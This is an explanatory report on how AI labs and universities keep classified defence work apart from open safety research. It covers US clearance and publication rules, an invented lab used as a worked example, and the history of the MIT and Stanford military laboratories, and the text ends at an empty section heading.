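# How AI labs keep classified defence work apart from safety research

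## What is being kept apart, and what would count as independence?

OpenAI's safety researchers post notes and unfinished ideas on the company's *Alignment Research Blog*. *Hello World*, the introductory post, says these include work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Other OpenAI staff help the US military run the company's models on classified networks, under terms set out in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). A safety researcher without a security clearance cannot see what the models do on those networks, and a colleague who has one cannot write freely about it.

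Universities, public research institutes and AI companies that take defence contracts must by law keep secret work away from people whom the government has not approved to see it. Some of them also want to keep the demands of military work out of research that they mean to keep open, including safety research, which studies whether AI systems behave as intended, what harm they can do and how to prevent it. An arrangement that keeps secrets very well can still do little to protect open research from those demands.

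Many more AI companies came into this position in 2026. In May the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) announced deals with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI systems on its classified networks (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). By September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters that military users of Maven, a system from the contractor Palantir, had already seen newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Much military AI work is unclassified, including the work done with the ChatGPT that the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

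### Classified information, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that a government has legally marked as secret. Classified work is research, engineering or support that uses it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the basic US rules. Only an official with written authority can originally classify information, and that official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or scientific matters relating to national security. The level of classification depends on the expected harm from disclosure. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally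 grave damage".

The ownership condition leaves a lot of AI research outside the classification system. A company that studies its own model for its own purposes normally produces nothing that the government owns or controls, and officials may not classify basic science that has no clear relation to national security. So the Pentagon's use of a model does not make everything about it secret. But one of the eight categories covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and many safety researchers look for vulnerabilities. If one of them finds, while working on a military contract, that a model misreads a certain kind of intelligence report, the finding could easily qualify for classification.

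Anyone who summarises or restates classified material in a new document must also carry over its marking. Officials can classify a collection of harmless facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. If an official cannot name an earlier date for release, the marking normally lasts ten years and can last up to 25, even though an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

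A clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information up to a given level. It is easy to mistake it for a pass to everything at that level. Under the order, a person needs the clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and also a need to know, which means that the person's task requires the particular secret in question. The order defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch. A safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance who suspects that a model is doing badly at some job, but whose own task does not involve that job, has no right to go and look. (Organisations need a permission of their own, a facility clearance, before they can hold classified contracts.)

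In 2026 Pentagon officials discussed a plan to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Until then, AI models had read classified data to answer questions but had not learned from it. Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Most of the people who built the model would therefore be unable to inspect the data it had learned from.

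### Six things an organisation can separate

An organisation that does both classified defence work and safety research can draw the boundary between its classified and open sides in six places. Brackley, an invented example, is a lab with 400 employees, a respected safety team of 30 and a new defence contract.

| What the lab can separate | What full separation would mean | What Brackley does |
|---|---|---|
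| Legal entity | A different company or institution signs the classified contracts | Split: a subsidiary, Brackley Federal, signs them |
| Site | Classified work has its own premises, closed to uncleared people | Split: a guarded floor across town |
| Computer network | The two sides run on unconnected machines | Split: a copy of the model goes in, and nothing comes out without a security review |
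| Staff | Nobody works on both sides | Shared: 12 engineers and two safety researchers have clearances and divide their week |
| Money | Each side lives off its own income | Shared: the defence contract pays a third of the safety team's budget |
| Governing body | Different people direct each side | Shared: one chief executive and one board run both |

A security inspector would probably be satisfied with Brackley, because the guarded floor and unconnected machines meet an inspector's requirements. The safety team has less reason to be satisfied. It will lose ten people if the contract lapses. The executive who decides whether it can publish an embarrassing result about the model also has to get the contract renewed. The team's two cleared members know things about the model that they cannot tell the other 28.

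Suppose Brackley had done the reverse. It keeps one legal entity and one building with a locked room, but an endowment pays for the safety team and a separate board appoints its head. The Pentagon would have much less power over the safety team, even though an organisation chart would show less separation. The number of the six that an organisation has split is therefore a rather poor measure of independence, and the ones that are easiest to show a visitor (the subsidiary, the building and the network) don't determine who funds the safety team or has authority over it.

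Real institutions combine the six just as freely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) allows classified work only in semi-autonomous units that have no association with academic departments. Professors may still take part as consultants or on formal leave from their departments, so the university separates its organisational units more strictly than its people.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025, as it had always planned, and installed OpenAI's o3 model there for national security research. Venado had spent its first year on work that included materials science, disease treatment and the resilience of the energy grid. Splitting a network can therefore deprive the unclassified side of equipment as well as information, because a supercomputer in practice serves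 only one network, whereas an engineer can divide a week between two.

### The four parts of research independence

Research independence is researchers' freedom to choose their questions, see the relevant evidence, publish their results, and object or refuse without penalty. A lab can grant some of these freedoms but restrict others, so a general assurance that its researchers are "independent" is hard to assess.

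Choosing research questions is the part of independence that universities have written about longest. Carnegie Mellon promises to let its faculty do research "on topics of their own choosing", as long as the work fits the university's overall purposes. The equivalent for a safety researcher at a company would be permission to study how the company's model behaves in military planning, even when no customer has asked for the study and no manager is keen to hear the results.

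Seeing the evidence matters more for AI than for many other subjects, because a model's faults often show up only in use. Someone who can test only the public version, with invented prompts, can't see what analysts type into the model on a classified network or what they do with its answers. Both may be quite different from what the tests cover.

Both the law and career incentives affect whether researchers publish. At Carnegie Mellon University, research that outsiders cannot review does not count towards promotion, reappointment or a student's academic credit, so a secret result has little professional value until it is released.

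The Obama administration's order gives limited support to the right to object. People with authorised access who believe that a classification is improper may challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review, with an appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law or to prevent embarrassment. But the procedure covers only whether information is properly classified. It does not help a researcher who thinks that the work itself is unsafe and wants to stop doing it, or anyone without access. It also excludes documents that a person must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement, which may well include a cleared safety researcher's draft paper.

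An arrangement that helps with one of these freedoms can damage another. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provides for "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" (alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making models pursue the aims that people intend). This lets safety researchers see evidence they would otherwise miss, but it restricts what they can publish. They have to check what they may say for the rest of their lives, and if something classified changes their mind about a result they have already published, they may be unable to explain why. If the whole safety team stays on the open side, its researchers can publish whatever they find, but they learn nothing about the deployments where mistakes could kill people.

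In July 2026 OpenAI published a set of principles that, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), also apply to its existing Pentagon work. In them, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited", and commits to sharing lessons from particular cases within the company only as far as legal and security obligations allow. A safety researcher outside the classified work could therefore work under rules shaped by cases whose details they cannot see.

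Carnegie Mellon's policy limits professors' choice of topic in order to keep its departments open. A professor can do classified research only outside the department, and gets no academic credit for it until the results are public. The university acknowledged the tension between open publishing and free choice of topic, and described the policy as an attempt to resolve it.

Making classified work easier to refuse can also make evidence of problems harder to get. If the work happens in a separate unit with its own staff, people who object to it can simply not apply. The unit then fills with people who have no objections, and those most inclined to notice a problem never see the work. This effect is inferred from how such units recruit and has not been measured, but it likely happens to some degree.

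### Keeping secrets in and keeping influence out

Separation can keep classified information from people without permission to see it, and it can keep whoever pays for the classified work from steering the safety research. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these purposes as evidence about the other.

Defence work can influence safety research even if no classified information leaks, through budgets, what managers reward and what a customer asks of a product. For example, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. When a model should decline a request is one of the central questions of safety research. A customer can write its preferred answer into a contract, and guards and unconnected networks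 do not prevent that.

The two purposes also call for different tests. The test for secrets is whether an unauthorised person gained access, and the government has strong reasons to find out. Under the order, contractors and grantees who disclose classified information face sanctions even if they were only negligent. The test for influence is whether the safety team would have asked the same questions, seen the same evidence, published the same papers and objected with the same consequences if the contract had never existed. Nobody can run that comparison, so the only evidence is indirect, such as who approves publications, where the salaries come from, which projects stopped after the contract began and what happened to the people who complained.

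Carnegie Mellon's policy is an example of rules meant mainly to protect openness. It defines "restricted research" as classified work and any other research that delays publication by more than six months, including work on a company's trade secrets. Both do the same damage to a department where people expect to discuss their work, though a policy meant only to guard government secrets would have no reason to group them. In doubtful cases the university weighs what a project would add to public knowledge against the harm it might do to the climate for open research. Every year a university council reviews a list of all restricted contracts, with the sponsor and amount of each, and reports to the faculty and student senates.

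These purposes sometimes conflict. Need-to-know rules protect secrets by limiting how many people know them. Detecting a sponsor's influence requires informed people who do not depend on the sponsor, and tighter access leaves fewer of them. A lab that restricts access to improve security could therefore make it harder to tell whether its safety research has shifted to suit the sponsor.

The arrangements described below are judged by the second purpose, keeping influence out, so a perfect security record counts for little. Safety researchers must still be able to choose their questions, see the evidence, publish and refuse work once a defence contract is in place.

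## What does US law require of an organisation that does classified work?

Universities, AI companies and shipyards all come under the same federal rule when they do classified work for the US government. The rule is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its current text is in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The National Industrial Security Program is the system through which the government lets outside organisations hold classified information. The rule is meant to protect classified information that the government gives to contractors or that contractors develop for it. Many of its provisions affect research independence, though it does not address that subject directly.

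The rule applies once a contract, grant or other agreement requires the organisation's people to have access to classified information. A company could in principle give the Pentagon a model to run on a secret network that no company employee sees. The company might then need no clearance, and its safety researchers would learn nothing about how the model was used. If the contract has company engineers fixing faults on that network, or safety staff monitoring the model there, those people need access and all of the rule's requirements apply.

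### Getting and keeping a facility clearance

An organisation can get a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it. It can't apply on its own. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the part of the rule on facility clearances, also requires the organisation to need access for a legitimate government purpose. This makes outside scrutiny difficult, because a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour can't get itself cleared to check what a company's model does on a classified network. Its most likely sponsors are the agency that uses the model and the company that sells it.

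The organisation must also exist under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful dealing and employ enough cleared people to run its security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees these requirements for Pentagon contracts. A company needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises, so it can hold a facility clearance while its staff do all their classified work in government buildings.

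Under the regulations in the eCFR, three officials must each hold a personal clearance at the same level as the facility's: the senior management official, who has final authority over the site's operations; the facility security officer, who directs its security measures; and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme, which looks for employees who might misuse their access. One person can hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official must stay fully informed about the classified operations and may not delegate accountability for them, but no provision gives the head of safety research a similar right to be informed.

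For everyone else, the organisation must keep its requests for clearances to the minimum that the work needs, and may not build up what the rule calls "a cache of cleared employees". A cleared person who already holds the information decides whether a colleague needs it for a task essential to a classified contract or programme. A lab therefore cannot clear its whole safety team just because they might later want access. Whether safety researchers need to know depends a good deal on a few lines of the contract, which their team probably did not negotiate. Those who do safety monitoring have an obvious need to know if the contract makes it one of the tasks, but a much weaker case if the contract doesn't mention safety.

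Employees can give up their access to classified information or ask the company to stop processing their clearance, but the employer must report the request and the reason for it to the government. The rule sets no penalty for withdrawing. However, if a researcher withdraws because the work seems unsafe, the people who decide on future clearances will have that objection on file, which may well discourage some people from doing so.

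An organisation that does classified work must keep classified material in approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms, and get its alarm systems approved before installing them. For each computer network, it must assess how sensitive the system is, choose and install security controls, test them and send the results to the government. The government must authorise the system before any classified data goes in. Later changes that affect security may require a new authorisation, so an update that improves a model's safety training could reach the public version well before the classified one. Users of the network must also accept monitoring, and the government can use the results against them in criminal or administrative proceedings.

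Government inspectors return at intervals they choose, sometimes without notice, and may examine any area or container that the organisation controls. The organisation must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result in writing. If it finds serious problems, the government can suspend the organisation's eligibility for new classified contracts or revoke its clearance. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of a separate scheme for checking cybersecurity on contractors' unclassified systems. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which carried out the suspension, did not change the requirements for classified work.

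### Excluding directors and parent companies

The rule covers anyone who owns a majority of the organisation or can influence its management, including board members who have never held a clearance and don't want one. Under the eCFR's text, the government can require each such person to hold a clearance or let the board formally exclude that person from classified information.

To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution in set wording and sends the government a copy. The resolution affirms that the director will not require classified information, will not have it and can be effectively kept away from it. It also affirms that the director "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the organisation's policies or practices in carrying out classified contracts. (A second version covers only the higher levels, for a director who may see Secret material but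 not Top Secret.)

The clause about position complicates safety oversight. A director who can stop a classified deployment on safety grounds can affect how the organisation performs the contract, and the Pentagon might consider a stoppage adverse. On a plain reading, a director may stay uncleared only if they have little power over the classified work. The rule doesn't define "adversely", so an official might accept that a safety vote falls outside it. But the resolution for managers who are waiting for a clearance covers only access, which suggests that the drafters meant the clause about position to apply to people who stay uncleared permanently.

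Universities can exclude members of their governing bodies in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, reproduced on FindLaw, mentions regents and trustees. Several universities have added their own policies to the federal requirements.

The government must normally find a parent company eligible before it will consider a subsidiary. If the subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may instead exclude the entire parent, according to CustomsMobile's copy of 32 CFR Part 2004, the directive on how agencies run the programme. The standard resolution uses the same wording for companies as for directors, so a board affirms that its company's owner is in no position to harm the company's classified work.

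This arrangement appeals to a lab that wants to keep defence work at a distance, because the subsidiary holds the contract, the parent is excluded, and the safety team stays in the parent with its open network and foreign colleagues. But a subsidiary may share classified information with its parent only if both have facility clearances and the recipient has a need to know. The parent's safety team and board would therefore lose any right to learn how the subsidiary's customer uses the model the parent built.

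### Foreign owners

The rule goes much further when the owner is foreign. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* treats a US organisation as under FOCI if a foreign interest can direct its affairs in a way that might expose classified information or harm its performance of a classified contract. That power can come from owning shares or from influence over who sits on the board. The government then chooses a remedy that fits the degree of control, and the eCFR describes four main ones.

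| Arrangement | When it may be enough | What happens on the board | Limits on the company's classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat | The board certifies every year that the shareholder has no access to secrets | None listed |
| Security control agreement | The foreign investor has a right to a seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director | None |
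| Special security agreement | The foreign investor effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a voice but may not have a majority | Top Secret and some other sensitive material usually needs a finding that access is consistent with national security |
| Proxy agreement | The same | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and sit on the board | None |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner can only collect the profits, though it may also have a say in decisions such as a merger or the sale of the company. The proxy holders, like the outside directors in the other agreements, must have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. Unless a board resolution is enough, the company also sets up a permanent government security committee of its board. The committee's chair must approve the choice of security officer, and reports to the government each year on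 every breach of the agreement. A foreign interest can also have influence without owning any of the company, for instance as a lender or a large customer. The government can then, for example, ask the company to cut or diversify its foreign income, or to separate the unit that does classified work.

The government requires serious protections to keep foreign owners from influencing classified contracts: disinterested directors, a say over a key appointment, a yearly report to an outside body and less dependence on one customer's money. A safety team worried about its sponsor would welcome the same protections, but the rule does not require a company to use them to protect its research from the Pentagon, which may be a much larger customer than any foreign one.

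### What researchers may publish

People given access to classified information must sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, which binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. A separate agreement for the most sensitive intelligence material also requires signers to submit related writing for review before publishing it. Federal regulations (eCFR) require employers to report any employee who refuses to sign.

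An organisation with a classified contract must get approval before it publishes even unclassified information about the contract, including in sales brochures and reports to shareholders. It may normally announce that it has won the contract, describe the subject in general terms and give the total value. Declassification does not by itself give the organisation permission to publish. If classified information appears in the newspapers, the organisation must keep protecting it until the government tells it otherwise.

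Many Pentagon contracts contain a further clause that applies even if nothing in the contract is classified. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), from the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS), forbids contractors to release to outsiders any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract" or to a related programme without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the reply and lists no grounds for refusal. It exempts information that is already public and, under certain conditions, fundamental research. So a safety researcher may need the Pentagon's permission to release findings about an unclassified military chatbot, even if they would embarrass the Pentagon.

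The clause's exact wording can vary, so a lab has to read its own contract to know what it may publish. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains a version adapted for a deal run by an "agreement officer". The Department of Defense's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* shows that the part of DFARS governing the clause's use has also been under an interim rewrite since February 2026.

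The exemption for fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, production and "product utilization". The policy was to keep the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. It could not otherwise restrict the research or its publication unless a statute provided for it.

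*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, reported academics' relief but warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. The Pentagon had to remind its own officials of the policy in 2008, in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, and again in 2010. The Department of Defense (2013) then changed the DFARS clause to put the two memoranda into effect.

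The exemption applies only if the contracting officer determines in writing, after the parties have negotiated the project's scope, that the project is fundamental research. The project also may not involve any of the sensitive unclassified information that the Pentagon calls covered defence information. The sponsor therefore decides whether the researcher is free of the sponsor's review. This works reasonably well for a university group with a grant to study, say, why neural networks make confident mistakes. A study of how a company's model behaves when military planners use it looks much more like "product utilization", and the directive probably doesn't protect it.

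US law also limits when the government can classify safety research that a company pays for itself. Under the eCFR's text, information that a contractor produces outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets the usual condition about government ownership or control and also incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received. Findings by researchers who have never seen classified material are very unlikely to incorporate any, but a team with cleared members would find that harder to prove. This is one of the few rules under which separating cleared staff from other researchers gives open research a legal benefit.

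If a company doing classified work thinks a result may be classified, it must protect the result as though it were and ask the interested agency to decide. A company that challenges a classification and gets no answer must wait 120 days before it can appeal. Nuclear weapons are a special case, since the Department of Energy can classify information about them that private researchers produced on their own. Researchers who test whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb should know this before they write up the results.

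### A lab with nine directors

Suppose Brackley, the invented lab with a safety team of 30, now signs a classified contract in its own name and has a facility clearance at the Secret level. The Pentagon uses its model to summarise Secret intelligence reports. Brackley has nine directors, all US citizens. Six have Secret clearances, and the board has formally excluded the other three from access to classified information. Ten of the safety researchers are foreign nationals, which under the rule means anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including long-term permanent residents. Two of the 20 Americans on the team have clearances.

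| Who | The classified use | Non-public but unclassified government information |
|---|---|---|
| Six cleared directors | Only what they need to know for the contract | Yes, within any handling limits |
| Three excluded directors | Nothing | Yes, within any handling limits |
| Two cleared safety researchers | Only what their tasks on the contract require | Yes, within any handling limits |
| 18 uncleared American researchers | Nothing | Yes, within any handling limits |
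| Ten foreign researchers | Nothing | Only if the contract provides for it |

The government can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorisation, but only in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is available. The authorisation never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so it would not help Brackley's ten. They may not be allowed to see the unclassified papers either, because the eCFR forbids contractors to give foreign persons non-public government information unless the contract specifies it. A third of the safety team may therefore be unable to read a Pentagon complaint about their own model.

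Brackley's board also has a safety committee of one cleared director and two excluded ones. The full committee cannot review the intelligence work, because the excluded directors may not read the papers or hear them discussed. The cleared director could review it alone, but only with a need to know. That need is easy to show if the contract requires a safety review by the board. Otherwise, the security officer could reasonably doubt that the review is essential to the contract. The rule requires some foreign-owned companies to have a board committee for security, but it requires no comparable committee for safety.

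Afterwards, the cleared member could share only unclassified information with the other two, perhaps just that the review had taken place and whether it had raised a concern. The other two would have to rely on that member's word when they voted.

Now suppose that the committee can veto any use of the model that it considers unsafe. The two excluded directors would then be the majority on a body that can halt a classified contract, although the board has told the government that they hold no such position. (That statement would be easier to support if they had only their two votes out of nine on the full board.) Brackley could ask the government to clear them, replace them with two cleared directors, or remove the committee's veto over classified work. Removing the veto would be quickest, and a security inspector would have no reason to object.

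## How do universities keep classified research out of academic departments?

American universities had to decide how much control to keep over classified work long before AI companies did. Several do this work in laboratories outside their academic departments, with separate buildings, staff and rules. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2014) lists seven universities with ties to such laboratories, including MIT, Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech, although one of the seven, Michigan, had already given up its laboratory. Other universities refuse classified work altogether. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) prohibits any research that is classified or requires university personnel to hold security clearances.

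Separate laboratories have protected students and open publishing on campus fairly well. They have done much less to reduce military research, and universities have less control over the laboratories than their formal authority suggests.

### Carnegie Mellon's two kinds of unit

Carnegie Mellon's 1988 policy confines restricted research (classified work, or anything that delays publication by more than six months) to the university's semi-autonomous units. It names two, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The president decides which units are semi-autonomous and must first consult the University Research Council and the Faculty Senate. The president does not need their consent, so professors who objected to a third unit could not use the policy to block it.

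Departments can still take money from companies that want some secrecy. A sponsor may ask for up to six months to secure patents and 30 days to remove its own confidential information from a draft. If a student intends to submit the work for credit, the sponsor may ask only for the 30 days. The university's sponsored research office checks every proposal and contract against these limits and refers any that break them to the research council, which advises the provost.

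Students may occasionally take jobs in the semi-autonomous units, where they also have protections. Before starting restricted work, they must receive a written warning that it can't count towards a degree while it stays restricted. No department may make such work a condition of admission or financial aid. Lifting the restrictions later is little help to a doctoral student who has to finish next year, so the policy discourages students from joining projects that might stay secret indefinitely.

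The policy sets no explicit limit on how much classified work the units may do, but the university expects classified projects never to make up "more than a small fraction" of any unit's research.

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a type of laboratory that a university or other contractor runs for the government. In June 2025 the Pentagon renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run it for five years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, it is the only FFRDC that focuses on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. One of its teams analyses and responds to security flaws in AI systems, and the institute leads a national initiative on engineering AI for defence. Some of the university's work closest to safety research therefore takes place in a unit whose researchers may have to withhold their results.

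Carnegie Mellon keeps close ties with the SEI. The same announcement lists access to the university's researchers as one of the institute's strengths, and the vice president for research credits the SEI with putting Carnegie Mellon "squarely at the center" of national ambitions in AI. The university wants the SEI and its academic departments to share expertise without the rules of one spreading to the other.

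### The same boundary at three other universities

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, another FFRDC, for the Pentagon at an air force base in Lexington, Massachusetts. The Wikipedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* lists a budget of $1 billion in fiscal 2024 and a staff of 4,500. The laboratory's *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019) tells new staff that its Top Secret facility clearance depends on good marks in its sponsors' security assessments.

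Johns Hopkins's 2005 policy, which the Wisconsin group reprinted along with MIT's, bans classified research on every academic campus but exempts the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) as a "non-academic division". The University of New Mexico's rules include no similar laboratory. Its *Classified Research Policy* (2026), in force since May, instead sends cleared professors, staff and students to government contracting agencies' facilities.

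| | Carnegie Mellon | MIT | Johns Hopkins | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Semi-autonomous units | Lincoln Laboratory; on campus only by exception | APL or another non-academic site | A government contracting agency's facility, never university property |
| Staff | The units' own; professors as consultants or on internal leave | Lincoln's own; professors may collaborate | APL's own; professors may take part | The university's own people, with clearances |
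| Student theses | Restricted work counts only after release | None that needs a clearance or security review, unless the provost approves | No classified material towards a degree | No classified data |
| Tenure and promotion | Restricted work counts only after release | The open-research policy has no specific rule | Classified work does not count | No specific rule, but classified data may not go into publications |
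| Approval | Sponsored research office; the research council and provost if a contract breaks the rules | The provost, after consulting a faculty committee, for any exception on campus | The division's research office; the president if the project's existence or sponsor is secret | The security officer reviews each contract before signature |

New Mexico is the strictest about keeping classified work at a separate site, but it separates almost nothing else. The university holds the facility clearance, its president is the senior official responsible for security, and a professor can run a classified project at the site and teach on campus the same day. The policy recognises a professor's right to choose classified research, within the university's other rules. The approval procedure is mostly about protecting secrets. The project manager justifies each clearance and the security officer checks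 the contract, but no one has to consider whether the research belongs at a university.

The University of Louisville generally turns down classified contracts but considers exceptions case by case, according to its *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010). The researcher's dean and the executive vice president for research both review an unclassified summary, which must explain what new knowledge the project may produce. The university refuses sponsors that want to stay anonymous and any programme whose main purpose is to kill people. A small university without its own military laboratory can therefore have stricter rules about the content of military research than a university that has built one.

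Johns Hopkins deliberately shares a governing body with its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). A subcommittee of the university's trustees oversees the direction and quality of APL's programme, including the classified part, and a number of trustees and senior officers need clearances to do so. If the university excluded its trustees from classified information, it would lose this means of overseeing its own laboratory.

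### What crosses the boundary

All four universities let professors do both classified and open work, and Johns Hopkins does not restrict private consulting on classified matters. Consulting and formal leave keep classified documents out of the department. But professors come back with classified knowledge they can't share with their students, and Carnegie Mellon relies on their "considerable judgment" to do open research without revealing it.

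Some cleared professors rewrite a classified problem in unclassified form for their research groups, or publish an unclassified version of a secret result. Suppose a military radar keeps mistaking birds for drones, and the details are Secret. The professor can ask a doctoral student to use public data to build a better system for telling small moving objects apart, and the student can publish all of it without revealing anything secret. But the military has still set the topic, and the student can't check whether the method solves the original problem or decide whether they want to work on that problem. This approach protects publishing very well but does little for the other three parts of research independence.

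MIT's professors often need to read classified material to advise the government. In 2002 a faculty committee recommended that the university hold clearances for them but keep the documents off campus, at Lincoln Laboratory or the independent Draper Laboratory nearby. The committee's report, *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), also described how secrecy could reach the campus through joint research. Lincoln's contract required government approval before anyone released information from the laboratory, classified or not. The Pentagon could therefore review a paper that a professor wrote with Lincoln staff, even if Lincoln had funded none of the professor's work. The committee suggested asking the Pentagon for a separate fund to support joint research on campus without this condition.

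MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* still warns researchers that work there is open only to US citizens and other authorised US persons, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers. Work there can also bring publication limits that make a project lose its exemption as fundamental research.

In the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, which began in 2019, Air Force personnel work with researchers from the MIT campus and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on unclassified AI projects. A ban on classified work doesn't affect a programme like this, because its papers can be public. The Air Force can still influence which problems get money and people, and students get to know a possible employer.

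Chan and colleagues reported that MIT professors occasionally felt pushed into informal agreements with government and company sponsors, usually to secure funding. A sponsor might want early access to results, or have views on which graduate assistants were suitable. The sponsored research office can't catch agreements that aren't written into a contract, so the committee proposed a standing faculty body where people could raise such cases.

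### How the model arose

MIT began moving classified work off campus well before the protests of 1969. During the Second World War the university ran the Radiation Laboratory, a secret radar project whose staff grew to nearly 4,000. When the Air Force asked for an air defence laboratory in 1950, MIT's president, James Killian, believed that classified research did not belong on the Cambridge campus, which was also short of space. The new Lincoln Laboratory got its own buildings near an airfield and took over classified work from one of the campus laboratories.

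A second large laboratory, the Instrumentation Laboratory, stayed under MIT's direct control. Founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, it developed guidance systems for the Polaris and Titan missiles and for the Apollo moon missions. It mixed secrecy with teaching to a degree that MIT's rules now forbid, and until the late 1960s it had a "thesis declassification officer". MIT discussed loosening or ending its ties with both laboratories in 1956 and 1963, but did nothing either time. In 1965 a visiting committee warned about the laboratories' "natural tendency to expand".

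Stanford had even less separation. In 1966, the university admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years (Leslie, 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*). W. R. Rambo, who defended such contracts, told colleagues that nearly all of the laboratories' faculty and a third of their students had clearances.

Stanford also owned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which it had founded in 1946 to do contract research for industry. Commercial clients did not pay enough to keep SRI going, so a new director sought military contracts. By 1965 these contracts brought in roughly 64% of SRI's revenue. By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with 1,000 professors at the university.

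In March 1969, at the height of the Vietnam War, professors and students at MIT organised a one-day stoppage of research. President Howard Johnson asked a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school, to review the two laboratories. The panel recommended more civilian work, closer educational ties with the campus, fewer clearance barriers and a standing committee to review projects, but it did not recommend that MIT give up either laboratory.

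Reviewing projects individually proved difficult. According to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, every member of the panel thought the Poseidon missile had advanced too far beyond basic research to suit a university laboratory, but they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought the aircraft might be used for travel between cities, but the linguist Noam Chomsky expected governments to use them mainly against insurgents.

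That October the executive committee of MIT's governing body barred new work on systems that the military intended to deploy as weapons. Draper retired soon afterwards. He told reporters that he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, and asked, "But why tear down what we've already built up?" (The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) carried his remarks, along with his warning that a lack of civilian money would drive researchers away.)

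In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT could not keep running Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory under the new restriction. Lincoln could continue much as before, because it did what The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* described as broader development work. The Instrumentation Laboratory took Draper's name that year and became an independent non-profit company on July 1, 1973.

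In April 1969, students at Stanford occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and used its print shop to publish what they found out about the lab's contracts. Within a week of a mass meeting on the subject, the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. About $2 million of contracts could no longer be carried out there.

A committee of professors and students was meanwhile considering what to do about SRI. Most members wanted Stanford to sell the institute to itself, on condition that it gave up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other work they considered morally offensive. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and redirect the research. In May the trustees instead announced a sale without restrictions. SRI would pay 1% of its gross operating revenue each year until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue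 of $58 million, that would have taken more than 40 years.

### Did the defence work shrink?

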